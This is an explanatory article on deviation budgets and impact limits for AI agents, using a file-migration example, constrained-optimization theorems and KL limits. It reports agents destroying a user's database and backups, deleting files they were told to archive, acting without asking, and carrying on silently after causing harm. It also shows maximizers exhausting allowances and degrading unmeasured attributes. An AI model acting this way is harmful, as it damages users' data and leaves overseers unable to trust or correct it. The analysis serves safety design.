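# Whether optimizing agents use up the deviation they are allowed

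## What a deviation allowance is and why one is given

A deviation allowance, also called a deviation budget, is a fixed amount of deviation that the party carrying out an approved plan may cause without asking for further approval. A deviation is a measured departure from the plan or a measured side effect of carrying it out. The party carrying out the plan, called the executor, can be a contractor, a department, or an AI agent, which is a language model that works through a task by issuing commands to other software. Managers have long worked on much the same principle, called management by exception, when they leave staff to deal with ordinary variation and handle only the unusual cases themselves.

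In AI safety research, the idea goes back at least a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its objective covers only the box. The paper's suggested remedies included a penalty on changes to the environment and, as a variant, a limited "budget" of impact. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, thought a budget attractive because it would limit unintended effects "without neutralizing the AI system", but considered the difficulty of quantifying impact its weak point. On the podcast AXRP, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. Knocking over the vase qualifies because the robot could have gone around it. Deviation is a broader term that also includes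 departures from a plan that are necessary to achieve the objective.

### A file migration under an approved plan

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to move 40,000 files from an ageing server to a new one over a weekend. The agent drafts a plan, which the IT manager approves, to copy every file, keep names and folders as they are, preserve access rights, compare each copy with its original, and leave the old server untouched for a month before wiping it. On Saturday the agent runs into problems nobody foresaw. Thirty file names contain a colon, which the new server rejects. One folder belongs to an employee who left years ago and has no account on the new system. A payroll program is still writing to a folder that the agent is halfway through copying.

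The manager expected surprises but did not know which ones, and so approved the plan with an allowance of 100 points. Renaming a file uses 1 point, leaving out an apparent duplicate 2, changing who can open a folder 5, and pausing or reconfiguring another program 20. If an unplanned change would take the total past 100, the agent must stop and ask. A few actions are outside the scheme. For example, the agent may not delete anything from the old server without permission, however many points it has left.

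Taken literally, an allowance of zero would forbid the job. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI agents with limited impact, presents the most extreme version of this argument, that every act has some effect on everything after it, so no agent can have exactly zero impact. In the migration, the more ordinary problem is that no version of the approved plan can transfer the thirty file names unchanged.

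There can be a wide gap between a task as set and the world in which an agent performs it. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) took tasks in a simulated set of nine apps and planted up to four hazards around them, without changing the instruction or the correct result. One hazard was a command that fails without any sign of whether it took effect. The other three were texts that tempt the agent away from its task, such as a message from an acquaintance asking for something different. Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% with all the hazards present. Because Lia and Dipta designed the hazards, the drop measures how agents cope with surprises but does not measure how often surprises occur.

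### Why the executor cannot simply ask

Some discretion is unavoidable when one party works for another. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, attribute this to people delegating with short, under-specified instructions, which leave the agent to interpret the task and choose the steps. From 163,487 Reddit posts, they extracted 6,623 reports of agents that handled delegated work in ways their users did not expect. In 763 of these, the agent departed from the expected course, often a plan the user had approved, and in 276 it took a consequential action without asking. But 81 reports describe agents that asked when they should have gone ahead, and 35 describe agents that kept to a plan after it no longer fit the circumstances. The proportions are a poor guide to real frequencies, because people post about what annoys them and the Reddit counts showed no correlation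 with what users in a follow-up study had experienced. The reports do show that an agent can fail its user by following the plan as well as by departing from it.

Frequent requests for approval also wear out the person who answers them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most single requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was plainly dangerous, and they stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automatic checker, and the testers had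 no projects of their own at stake, so owners of real systems may well do better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fatigue outside the laboratory, with users approving everything blindly or switching the requests off.

One response is to have a person judge the plan once instead of judging each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as plan-level approval. Another is to limit how many questions the agent may ask. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), the agent is told that it may ask the user only a set number of optional questions, while confirmations that policy requires before a consequential action do not count towards the limit. The manager in the migration has in effect done both by approving the plan, letting the agent use 100 points freely, and requiring it to ask before any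 deletion.

Standing permissions, the more familiar tool, fix where an executor may act, whereas an allowance fixes how much it may change there. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide what to permit, observes that agents can respect every permission boundary and still exceed the scope of the task. The migration agent, for example, needs permission to write to every folder on the new server, and that permission alone would let it rename all 40,000 files.

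An allowance depends on an honest count, and the executor may be the wrong party to keep it. During a server migration in early 2026, Claude Code destroyed the live systems and backups of Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online teaching community, according to *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the software to treat the real system as a duplicate that was safe to delete. Grigorev, interviewed in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, put the first mistake earlier, in the decision to save money by running a second project on the first one's network. An agent keeping its own tally would have counted only a few points, because it would have believed it was clearing away a duplicate. Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 290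 public reports of agents mishandling files, found cases of agents deleting files they had been told to archive or rename. Among the reports of actual harm or a working exploit that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%. Their remedy is a file system that records the effects of each command and holds changes back until the user accepts them. A tally of deviation points could use the same record.

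### Caps, charges and rebates

The agent's score is the number of files it has settled by eight on Monday morning, either by copying and checking them or by setting them aside as duplicates. This score is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that captures only part of what the company wants. The company wants its staff to find their work on Monday and nothing else to break. If the agent sets aside a contract that only looked like a duplicate, the score still goes up by one, but the contract is lost when the old server is wiped a month later.

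There are several ways to connect the points with the score. A cap forbids deviation beyond the allowance but doesn't affect the score within it. Under a charge, the manager subtracts a penalty from the score for each point used, starting with the first. A rebate adds a reward for each point the agent leaves unspent. For example, the agent might finish the migration carefully, using 35 points and settling 39,900 files, or hastily, using 95 points and settling 39,940. Under a cap of 100, both ways are allowed and the hasty one wins by 40 files. A charge of one file per point reverses the order, with the careful way scoring 39,865 and the hasty way 39,845. A rebate of one file per unspent point also reverses it, with scores of 39,965 and 39,945.

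Research on side effects mostly works with charges. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b).

Here R_spec is the score that the designer specified, s is the state of the world that the agent brings about, b is a baseline state, and d is the distance between s and b. λ sets the size of the penalty and converts units of distance into units of score. The usual baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that this can be a bad choice, because an agent that does nothing while driving on a motorway will crash. Similarly, an agent that stops in the middle of a migration leaves the company's files split between two servers. An approved plan is a better baseline for the migration because somebody has already judged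 it acceptable.

The distance d is harder to get right. *Low impact* and the literature around it contain many measures that a clever agent could satisfy while doing damage. Lindner and colleagues give an example of a measure that counts the wrong thing. If a chemical plant's controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste, it will look for reactions that produce little waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would produce a larger amount of a harmless by-product. The measure in the migration example has the same weakness. Renaming a holiday photograph uses one point, the same as renaming the spreadsheet that the payroll program opens by name. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which proposes an explicit "impact budget", takes its unit from a small reference action, making a single paperclip, and expresses every other impact as a multiple of it. This defines the size of a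 point but leaves open whether two actions with equal points do equal harm.

### Three reasons to use an allowance

On Monday the manager finds that the agent has used 97 of its 100 points. There are at least three quite different explanations, and the manager can't tell from the total which is right.

The deviations may have helped with the goal. Setting a file aside as a duplicate is quicker than copying and comparing it, and opening the departed employee's folder to all staff is quicker than finding out who needs it. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent whose objective covers one aspect of its surroundings may disrupt the rest for "even a tiny advantage", and a strict maximizer will provably go right up to any cap that constrains it. The remedy is to stop rewarding shortcuts, either with a penalty larger than the gain or with a better score that no longer counts a hastily excluded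 file as settled. The remedy has to be selective, because renaming the thirty files with colons also helped with the goal, and the manager granted the allowance for exactly that sort of change.

The agent may also stand to lose whatever it does not use. Suppose the company moves one office a month and sets each month's allowance to the amount used the month before. An executor whose objective runs over several months then has a reason to use spare points on changes of no value, as public bodies do when they spend the rest of their budgets before the year ends. The fault lies in the rule that links one month's allowance to the last month's use. The company could instead let unused points carry over, or base the new allowance on how difficult the next office is to move. An agent that runs once, and whose score is final on Monday morning, has no future allowance to protect.

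The remaining possibility is that the agent is indifferent to how much of its allowance it uses. Suppose that while copying files it also puts folder names into a consistent style, which neither speeds up the work nor slows it down. Its score is the same whether it uses 40 points or 97, so it has no reason to use less, and the amount it uses depends on habits from training or the order in which it considers its options. A very small penalty for deviating would be enough to prevent this, as would an instruction to keep to the plan whenever two courses score equally. The same penalty would barely affect an agent that can copy forty more files by using sixty more points.

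The manager could probably use the log to tell these kinds of deviation apart. Deviations that serve the goal should cluster where they save time. Those that protect next month's allowance should come late, once the agent can see it will have points to spare, and idle ones should be scattered without much pattern. Real executors will often deviate for more than one reason at once.

### Side effects and resources

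In work on AI agents, "budget" can mean an allowance for side effects, which limits what the executor may change beyond its instructions. It can also mean a resource budget, which limits the money, time, or tokens the executor may use. Tokens are the pieces of text that providers count to measure a language model's work. The migration agent could have both, with an allowance of 100 points and a limit of six hours of running time. The two interact, because an agent that is short of time gains more from each shortcut.

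Most of the experiments concern resources. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, distinguish internal budgets, for an agent's own computation, from external ones, for its actions, and ask whether agents can estimate how much more they need. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives agents a sum of money to spend on paid tools. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents under limits on steps, tokens and calls to outside services. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) examines spending caps on coding agents and whether telling the agent about the cap makes a difference. Experiments on side effects have tended to use much simpler environments. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent moves around a small grid with a box in its way, and the side effect is pushing the box in a way that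 cannot be undone.

Findings about token limits apply only partly to limits on unplanned changes. In both cases, an agent has an objective, a quantity that can help to raise it, and a limit on that quantity. Evidence that an agent treats a token limit as an amount to consume is therefore some evidence about how it would treat an allowance of 100 points for deviations. But tokens are all alike and can be counted exactly, while somebody has to invent the scale for deviations. An agent can nearly always use extra tokens for more checking or another attempt, but it may have no use for extra deviation. A token or dollar limit can also be enforced by stopping the run. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* describes SWE-agent, an early coding agent that automatically submits whatever edits exist once a run exceeds its dollar limit, so the loss is a few dollars and perhaps an unfinished job.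 Stopping a run after the agent has deleted something is too late to prevent the deletion. Experiments with tokens therefore bear more directly on whether an agent uses its full allowance than on the harm that follows when it does.

One question is whether an executor with a goal will use up its allowance, and under what conditions it will stop short. A separate question is whether using it up matters. If the manager chose 100 points because the company could tolerate any changes totaling 100 points, a total of 97 is acceptable. If the manager expected about 30 and added the rest as a margin for bad luck, the agent has used that margin to pursue its goal. Even a manager who was content with 100 points of accidental change may object to 100 points of changes that the agent selected for their effect on its score, since the changes that raise the score most per point may be the ones that do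 more harm than their points indicate.

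## Why a maximizer goes to the limit, and when it stops short

A maximizer is an executor that always chooses the option with the highest score. Whether it uses its whole allowance depends mainly on whether a little more deviation would still raise its score at the cap. A small example shows this, and a theorem extends it to agents that make many decisions under uncertainty.

### A worked example

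Let x be the executor's total deviation, and suppose that its score is

V(x) = 100 + 12x − x².

With no deviation, the executor scores 100. The term 12x is its gain from shortcuts, and −x² reduces that gain because the executor takes the best shortcuts first and later ones add less. Further deviation raises the score at a rate of 12 − 2x, which starts at 12 and reaches zero at x = 6. Without a cap, the executor would therefore deviate by 6 and score 136.

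Under a cap of 4, the executor deviates by 4 and scores 132. Its score would rise at a rate of 12 − 8 = 4 per unit if the cap were loosened, a rate economists call the shadow price of the cap. The shadow price falls as the allowance grows, so a tenth of a unit more would add about 0.39 to the score, while a whole unit more would add only 3. Under a cap of 9, the executor still deviates by 6, leaving 3 units unused, and the shadow price is zero.

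| Cap | Deviation used | Left unused | Score | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 120 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 132 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 136 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 136 | 0 |

In every row, either nothing is left over or the shadow price is zero. The general rule is called complementary slackness and is written λ(B − x) = 0, where B is the cap and λ the shadow price. It means that an executor that would gain from more allowance has already used all it has. A manager can apply the rule without knowing the formula for V, by asking what the agent would do with ten more points. The shadow price is also the penalty per unit that would produce the same deviation without a cap. An executor that loses 4 for each unit maximizes 100 + 8x − x² and stops at 4.

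Shadow prices can rise steeply as a cap tightens. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tests an algorithm that learns which controller to use while keeping average overshoot within a budget. Cutting the budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the shadow price about 55-fold, from 0.11 to 6.04. In a second task, cutting the budget from 30 to 2 kelvin-hours per day raised it only from 0.10 to 0.34. The shadow price is roughly what an executor would gain by getting one unit of deviation left out of the count, so the count needs to be more trustworthy when the cap is tight.

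### The boundary theorem

The executor in the example chooses one number. An agent carrying out a real task makes a long series of choices, and chance affects what follows from each. The usual model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward and a cost for every action, and a limit on total cost. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The agent's problem is to find the policy π that

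maximizes J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ B.

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) and c(sₜ, aₜ) are the reward and cost of the action taken at step t, E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. In the file migration, a state would describe which files the agent has copied and what has gone wrong so far. The reward would be 1 for each file settled, the cost would be the points used, and B would be 100.

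*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every policy that would be best without the limit breaks it, then every policy that is best under the limit uses the budget exactly (J_c(π) = B). The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions and at least one policy that respects the limit.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the best policy under the cap left some allowance unused, for example by using 80 points on average and settling 39,900 files. Compare it with the policy that would be best without a cap, which by assumption breaks the cap. Say that it uses 180 points and settles 39,980 files. It must score strictly higher, because if the two merely tied, the 80-point policy would be a best policy overall that respects the cap, and the theorem assumes there is none. Now let the agent draw lots before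 it starts, following the unrestricted policy with probability 0.2 and the cautious one otherwise. Its average use is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 180 = 100 points, which the cap allows, and its average score is 39,916 files. The mixture beats the policy that was supposed to be the best, so no best policy can leave allowance unused. The argument works however little is left over. If the cautious policy π₁ leaves anything at all, the agent can follow the unrestricted policy π₂ with any probability up to

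(B − J_c(π₁)) / (J_c(π₂) − J_c(π₁)),

which is greater than zero.

The proof relies on rewards and costs averaging in this way. Fan and colleagues justify this with occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and any mixture of two policies' frequencies can be produced by a single policy. The problem therefore becomes a linear program, in which both the objective and the limits are linear. KL divergence measures how far an agent's choices are from those of a trusted policy. Limits on it are not linear, but a similar mixing argument works for them.

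Drawing lots also exposes a weakness in this kind of cap, which holds only on average. The agent uses 180 points on one weekend in five, but a manager who approves 100 points for a weekend presumably means the limit to apply to that weekend. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) make the same objection to constrained Markov decision processes, since an optimal policy may combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time.

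For agents that run on neural networks, the theorem holds only if the network can represent a policy as good as the true optimum. Fan and colleagues add a local result that does not need this condition. If changes to the policy that raise cost also tend to raise reward, and the unused budget is not too large, then the agent can use part of that budget to gain reward without exceeding the limit. The gain is approximately the budget used times the rate at which reward rises with cost. In the worked example with a cap of 4, an executor at x = 3 has one unit left, and using half of it should gain about 0.5 × 6 = 3. The exact gain is 2.75, because the rate falls as x increases.

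### When a maximizer leaves allowance unused

A maximizer stops short of the cap when what it would do without a cap already falls under it, as with the cap of 9. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, found this in some of their simulated robot tasks, where the limit was 25 units of cost per episode. In one task, a two-legged robot walks along a path and incurs cost whenever it steps into a hazard zone. On the easiest level, an agent trained to ignore cost ended at 15.0, so the limit didn't change which behavior was best. On the harder levels, where the hazards were closer together, the same kind of agent ended at 21.8 and then at 36.7, which is over the limit. A cap that has no effect on an easy job can therefore bind on a harder one, so a manager who sees points left over after a quiet weekend learns little about whether the cap will bind on a difficult weekend.

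Whether a limit constrains an agent can also depend on the kind of deviation. Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave a simulated car separate limits for driving through hazards, touching vases and moving vases at speed. Raising the hazard limit from 0 to 25 increased the car's hazard score from 2.66 to 5.89. The same increase in the limit for touching vases barely changed the score for touching them, from 0.34 to 0.38, because the car rarely touched them anyway.

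If an executor gains nothing from deviating, the theorem doesn't determine how much it will deviate. Every amount up to the cap is equally good, as with the migration agent that tidied folder names, and even a slight penalty per unit makes zero the best choice. The executor with the cap of 9, by contrast, does best with exactly 6 units and will take them.

Actions that use several points at once can also leave some points unused. Suppose an agent has 10 points left and three possible shortcuts, which use 7, 5 and 5 points and settle 40, 20 and 18 more files. It has enough points for the first alone or the other two together. A maximizer takes the first, which settles 40 files and leaves 3 points unused, because the other two use all 10 points but settle only 38. If the shortcuts don't affect one another, the number of unused points is always less than the number needed for any useful shortcut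 the agent passed up, since otherwise it would take that one too. In the migration, where renaming a file uses one point, this effect would leave very little unused as long as there were still files worth renaming.

This is the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) turns it into a decision process in which the agent passes along a row of items and takes or skips each one. Indivisible items matter less when the cap applies only to the average, because the agent can again randomize. If it always takes the 7-point shortcut and adds a 5-point one with probability 0.6, it uses exactly 10 points on average and settles 52 files. Randomizing no longer helps when the cap must hold in every run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that for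 any randomized policy there is a deterministic one that does at least as well and uses no more of the budget.

The type of cap also changes how hard the problem is to solve. According to *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024), the best randomized policy under a cap on average cost can be computed efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large cases. An executor that has to fit indivisible lumps under a strict cap may therefore leave points unused because it did not find the best combination.

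### Uncertainty and the safety margin

Executors often can't predict exactly how much they will deviate. Suppose that the actual deviation is the planned amount x plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the executor may exceed the cap of 4 in at most 5% of runs. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the plan has to satisfy

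x + 1.645 × 0.5 ≤ 4.

Planned use comes down from 4 to about 3.18, and the score at the planned deviation falls from 132 to about 128.

The margin of 0.82 depends on how unpredictable the deviation is and how rare breaches have to be. Doubling the standard deviation to 1 lowers planned use to 2.36. Keeping it at 0.5 but limiting breaches to 1% of runs lowers planned use to 2.84. If the executor could forecast its deviations with an error of only 0.1, it would plan for 3.84, so a more skilful executor should leave a smaller margin. The executor still exceeds the cap in exactly 5% of runs, the most the rule permits, so the margin is not evidence of restraint.

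A fine for breaches can have the same effect if it is large enough. With an error of 0.5, a fine of about 27 would also lead the executor to plan for 3.18. A fine of 3 would not enforce the cap, because the executor could deviate by 6, pay the fine and keep 133, more than the 132 it could get by complying. Firms that stay somewhat below a legal limit may be leaving a similar margin for error.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires measured how much difference the form of the cap makes. They trained agents to drive a simulated car to a series of goals with a budget of 25 units of cost. Some agents had to keep their average cost within the budget. Others had to keep overruns close to zero, with no penalty for cost below 25. Moghimi and Ávila Pires then ran 1,000 episodes for each of five training runs.

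| What the cap limits | How the agent was trained | Average reward | Average cost | Share of runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Across a range of budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Overruns only | Across a range of budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |
| Average cost | For this budget alone | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Overruns only | For this budget alone | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

Among the agents trained across a range of budgets, limiting overruns instead of average cost cut average cost by more than half and reduced reward by only 2%. Among those trained for this budget alone, it cut cost by 86% and reward by 18%. In both groups, the agents limited on overruns left most of the budget unused even though they earned nothing for doing so. Some of the leftover may be due to imperfect training, but it is also consistent with the margin needed to avoid overruns. The agents capped on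 average cost went over budget in about a third of their runs, and those runs had an average cost of 46 or more. When costs vary that much, avoiding almost every overrun takes a wide margin.

### Where trained agents end up

The boundary theorem describes the best possible policy, which training does not always find. Fan and colleagues tested this on a standard navigation task from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with rewards for reaching goals and costs for running into hazards. They compared two existing training methods, CRPO and ESPO, with their own new method. Both existing methods settled well inside the cost limit, while the new one ended close to it and earned the highest reward.

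It did so because it was designed to close the gap between the agent's cost and the limit. Each training step has two parts. One improves reward while leaving cost roughly unchanged, and the other moves cost towards the limit from above or below. The main measure of success, called boundary proximity, is the distance between the agent's cost and the limit, so leaving budget unused worsens the result just as overspending does.

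The second part of the step operates whether or not the agent benefits from more cost. Fan and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method brings cost to the limit from above or below, and the proof does not require the limit to bind. In the worked example with a cap of 9, the same rule would take the executor past its best point at 6 to 9, where it scores 127 instead of 136. An agent trained this way would have the allowance as a target and would use it up even when more deviation lowered its own score. Fan and colleagues intend the method for cases where the limit binds, where it makes sense as engineering.

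Other researchers also treat unused budget as a defect. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, judge their results on the principle that "the closer the cost is to the desired budget, the better the solution". On one driving task with a budget of 25, they credit their method with the closest cost, 26.9, even though that is over the budget and a rival method stayed within it at 21.0. Tomilin and colleagues write that some cautious agents "underutilize the available safety budget". Treating unused budget as a defect is reasonable unless the limit includes a reserve for bad luck, because these methods would train agents to use that reserve.

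Results from other experiments are mixed. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with seven safety methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25. The table below gives reward and cost on three of these for five of the methods and for PPO, a common training method that ignores cost. The table omits one method that subtracts cost from reward and has no limit, and another that ran far over the limit on all three.

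| Method | Navigation, level 1 (reward / cost) | Navigation, level 2 (reward / cost) | Humanoid running, level 1 (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 36.6 / 100.4 | 30.0 / 97.3 | 5,376 / 1,153 |
| PPOLag | 34.3 / 24.9 | 16.7 / 7.3 | 2,443 / 12.0 |
| PPOPID | 34.0 / 24.9 | 25.6 / 25.3 | 2,416 / 14.3 |
| P3O | 33.6 / 25.2 | 64.1 / 23.4 | 1,626 / 19.3 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 / 25.1 | 73.3 / 24.6 | 228 / 3.1 |
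| CRPO | 33.2 / 24.8 | 18.9 / 26.1 | 2,824 / 29.0 |

On the easier navigation task, all five methods ended within 0.2 of the limit, much as the theorem predicts, without any special instruction to use it up. On the humanoid task, where the robot incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit, four of the five ended well below the cost limit of 25. The agent that ignored cost earned about twice as much reward as any of them and ran up a cost of 1,153, so the limit almost certainly binds, and the low costs look like failures of training. FOCOPS, the clearest case, had the lowest cost of the five because it barely learned to run. Ending well below the limit can therefore be a sign of incompetence, which better training would probably remove.

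An agent can also end near the cost limit and still get far less reward than the limit allows. On the harder navigation task, FOCOPS and PPOPID ended at nearly the same cost, but FOCOPS got almost three times the reward. In a block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues changed one general training setting, which limits how far the policy can move in a single update. This raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, while cost stayed close to 25.

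The same method can end up under the limit in one experiment and over it in another. CRPO settled well under the limit in Fan and colleagues' experiment, but Ma and colleagues measured its cost at 29.9 against a budget of 25 on what appears to be the same task. The details of training evidently matter, and Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) suggest one reason in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*. An agent that reaches the limit too early in training can get stuck with a policy that stays within the limit but gets little reward, so their method brings the agent towards the limit gradually.

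Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced the agents' reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. In the worked example, the executor likewise loses 5 when the cap drops from 4 to 3 but gains only 3 when it rises from 4 to 5. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest plotting reward against budget and choosing the point where further allowance adds little reward. A manager could learn from such a curve what an allowance is worth to the executor, but not how much harm the extra deviation does.

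### Harm outside the measured total

A cap limits only what the measure of deviation counts. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what a maximizer does to everything its instructions leave out. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so at some point one can rise only if another falls. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing that objective.

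Their first theorem is that if the robot's improvements settle down to a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is short. Suppose one of the missing attributes were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in the objective. That would raise its score, so the state could not have been final. The robot uses up the missing attributes because lowering them frees resources and does not reduce its score.

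Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the objective. The four attributes compete for users' attention, so the model requires their squares to add up to no more than 100. The best arrangement sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximizes the sum of the first two raises each to about 7.1 and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, so early results would mislead the designers.

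According to a second theorem, optimizing an incomplete objective will eventually bring the person down to any level of value, however low, provided that an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. The theorem also requires that changing the world too much in any direction become either impossible or undesirable, for example because each additional unit of an attribute matters less to the person than the one before.

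A list that assigns points to deviations leaves out some things that matter, as a proxy objective does. Neither the migration plan nor its list of points mentions the date on which someone last changed each file. If copying is slightly faster without preserving dates, the agent gains by dropping the date from every file. It could drop all 40,000 dates without using any points, and the accountants who rely on them would discover the loss on Monday.

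Suppose the worked example also includes a second kind of deviation, y, that the cap doesn't count. It can range from 0 to 10, and each unit adds 2 to the score. Under a cap of 4, the executor chooses x = 4 and y = 10 and scores 152. Lowering the cap to 2 reduces x but leaves y at 10. If the two kinds of deviation could substitute for each other, a tighter cap would increase the uncounted kind.

Deviations that count for too few points cause a related problem, because a maximizer prefers the shortcuts that raise its score the most per point used. If a change does 5 points' worth of harm but counts as only 1, an executor that uses its whole allowance of 100 points on such changes does 500 points' worth of harm, and the log would still show full compliance with the cap.

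Harm looks more inevitable in the model than it usually is in practice. All of the model's attributes compete for the same resources, so damaging one always frees resources for another. Many real harms do nothing to raise an agent's score, so a maximizer has no reason to cause them. The theorems also describe the end point of optimization, which an agent with limited time may not reach. How close it gets depends partly on its ability, since in the same amount of time a more capable agent will find more shortcuts whose harm the score doesn't count.

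Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every missing attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain for the person. A cap on side effects is meant to approximate this, but someone first has to identify the attributes, and they expect the list to be long and partly unknown. The second is to revise the objective regularly. They prove that this can guarantee steady improvement if the person includes the attributes that currently matter most, the robot doesn't waste resources, and the world changes slowly enough between revisions for the person to react. For the migration, the manager could grant 20 points at a time, inspect the new server after each batch, and add missing items to the price list before granting more.

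## How an agent spends a limit on divergence from trusted behaviour

A price list for deviations misses whatever its author forgot to include. KL divergence, a measure that developers of language models use in training, needs no list. It compares how likely an agent is to take each possible action with how likely a trusted policy would be to take it. If π is the agent's policy and β is the base policy, the divergence in nats is

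KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / β(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions a.

Suppose the migration agent finds a file that looks like a duplicate. The base policy would copy and compare it 99 times in 100 and set it aside once. If the agent sets it aside half the time, its divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats.

If the base policy sets the file aside 1% of the time, an agent that always does so diverges from it by ln 100, or about 4.61 nats. In general, if a behaviour has probability p under the base policy, making it certain adds ln(1/p) nats of divergence. An agent therefore uses little of its limit to do what the base policy often does, and no finite limit allows it to do what the base policy would never do.

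A language model writes one token at a time. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves that the model's divergence over a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A limit on the total therefore works like the manager's 100 points. The agent can spread it evenly or use most of it at once.

Developers begin with a base model that predicts human text. They then use reinforcement learning to raise its score from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for adding a KL term: a model trained on the reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The term typically penalizes each nat of divergence from the base model rather than capping the total, but both methods lead to the same kind of policy.

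### The best policy under a KL limit

Let U(a) be the proxy score of action a. Among all policies within a given KL distance of β, the one with the highest average score has the form

π*(a) = β(a) exp(U(a)/λ) / Z,

where λ is a positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from the base policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

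Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Writing out the definitions shows that, for any policy π,

E[U] − λ KL(π‖β) = λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π*),

where E[U] is the average score under π. The left side is that average less a charge of λ per nat. On the right, only the last term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two policies are identical, so the best choice is π = π*.

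The policy π*, which is best under the penalty, is also best under a cap equal to its own divergence. If another policy within that cap scored higher, it would also do better than π* under the penalty, which is impossible. When the limit binds, *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) therefore sets λ so that the divergence equals the limit exactly. This states the boundary theorem's result more explicitly. The numbers below are for the duplicate-file example, with a score of 1 for setting the file aside and 0 for copying it.

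| Limit (nats) | Chance of setting the file aside | λ | Left unused (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.46 | 0 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.17 | 0 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0.39 |

λ is the shadow price of the limit, the gain in average score per extra nat. *ARES* (2025) likewise interprets the KL charge in its training method as the price of a deviation budget that adds up over tokens. With 5 nats the agent already sets every such file aside, so it has nothing left to buy.

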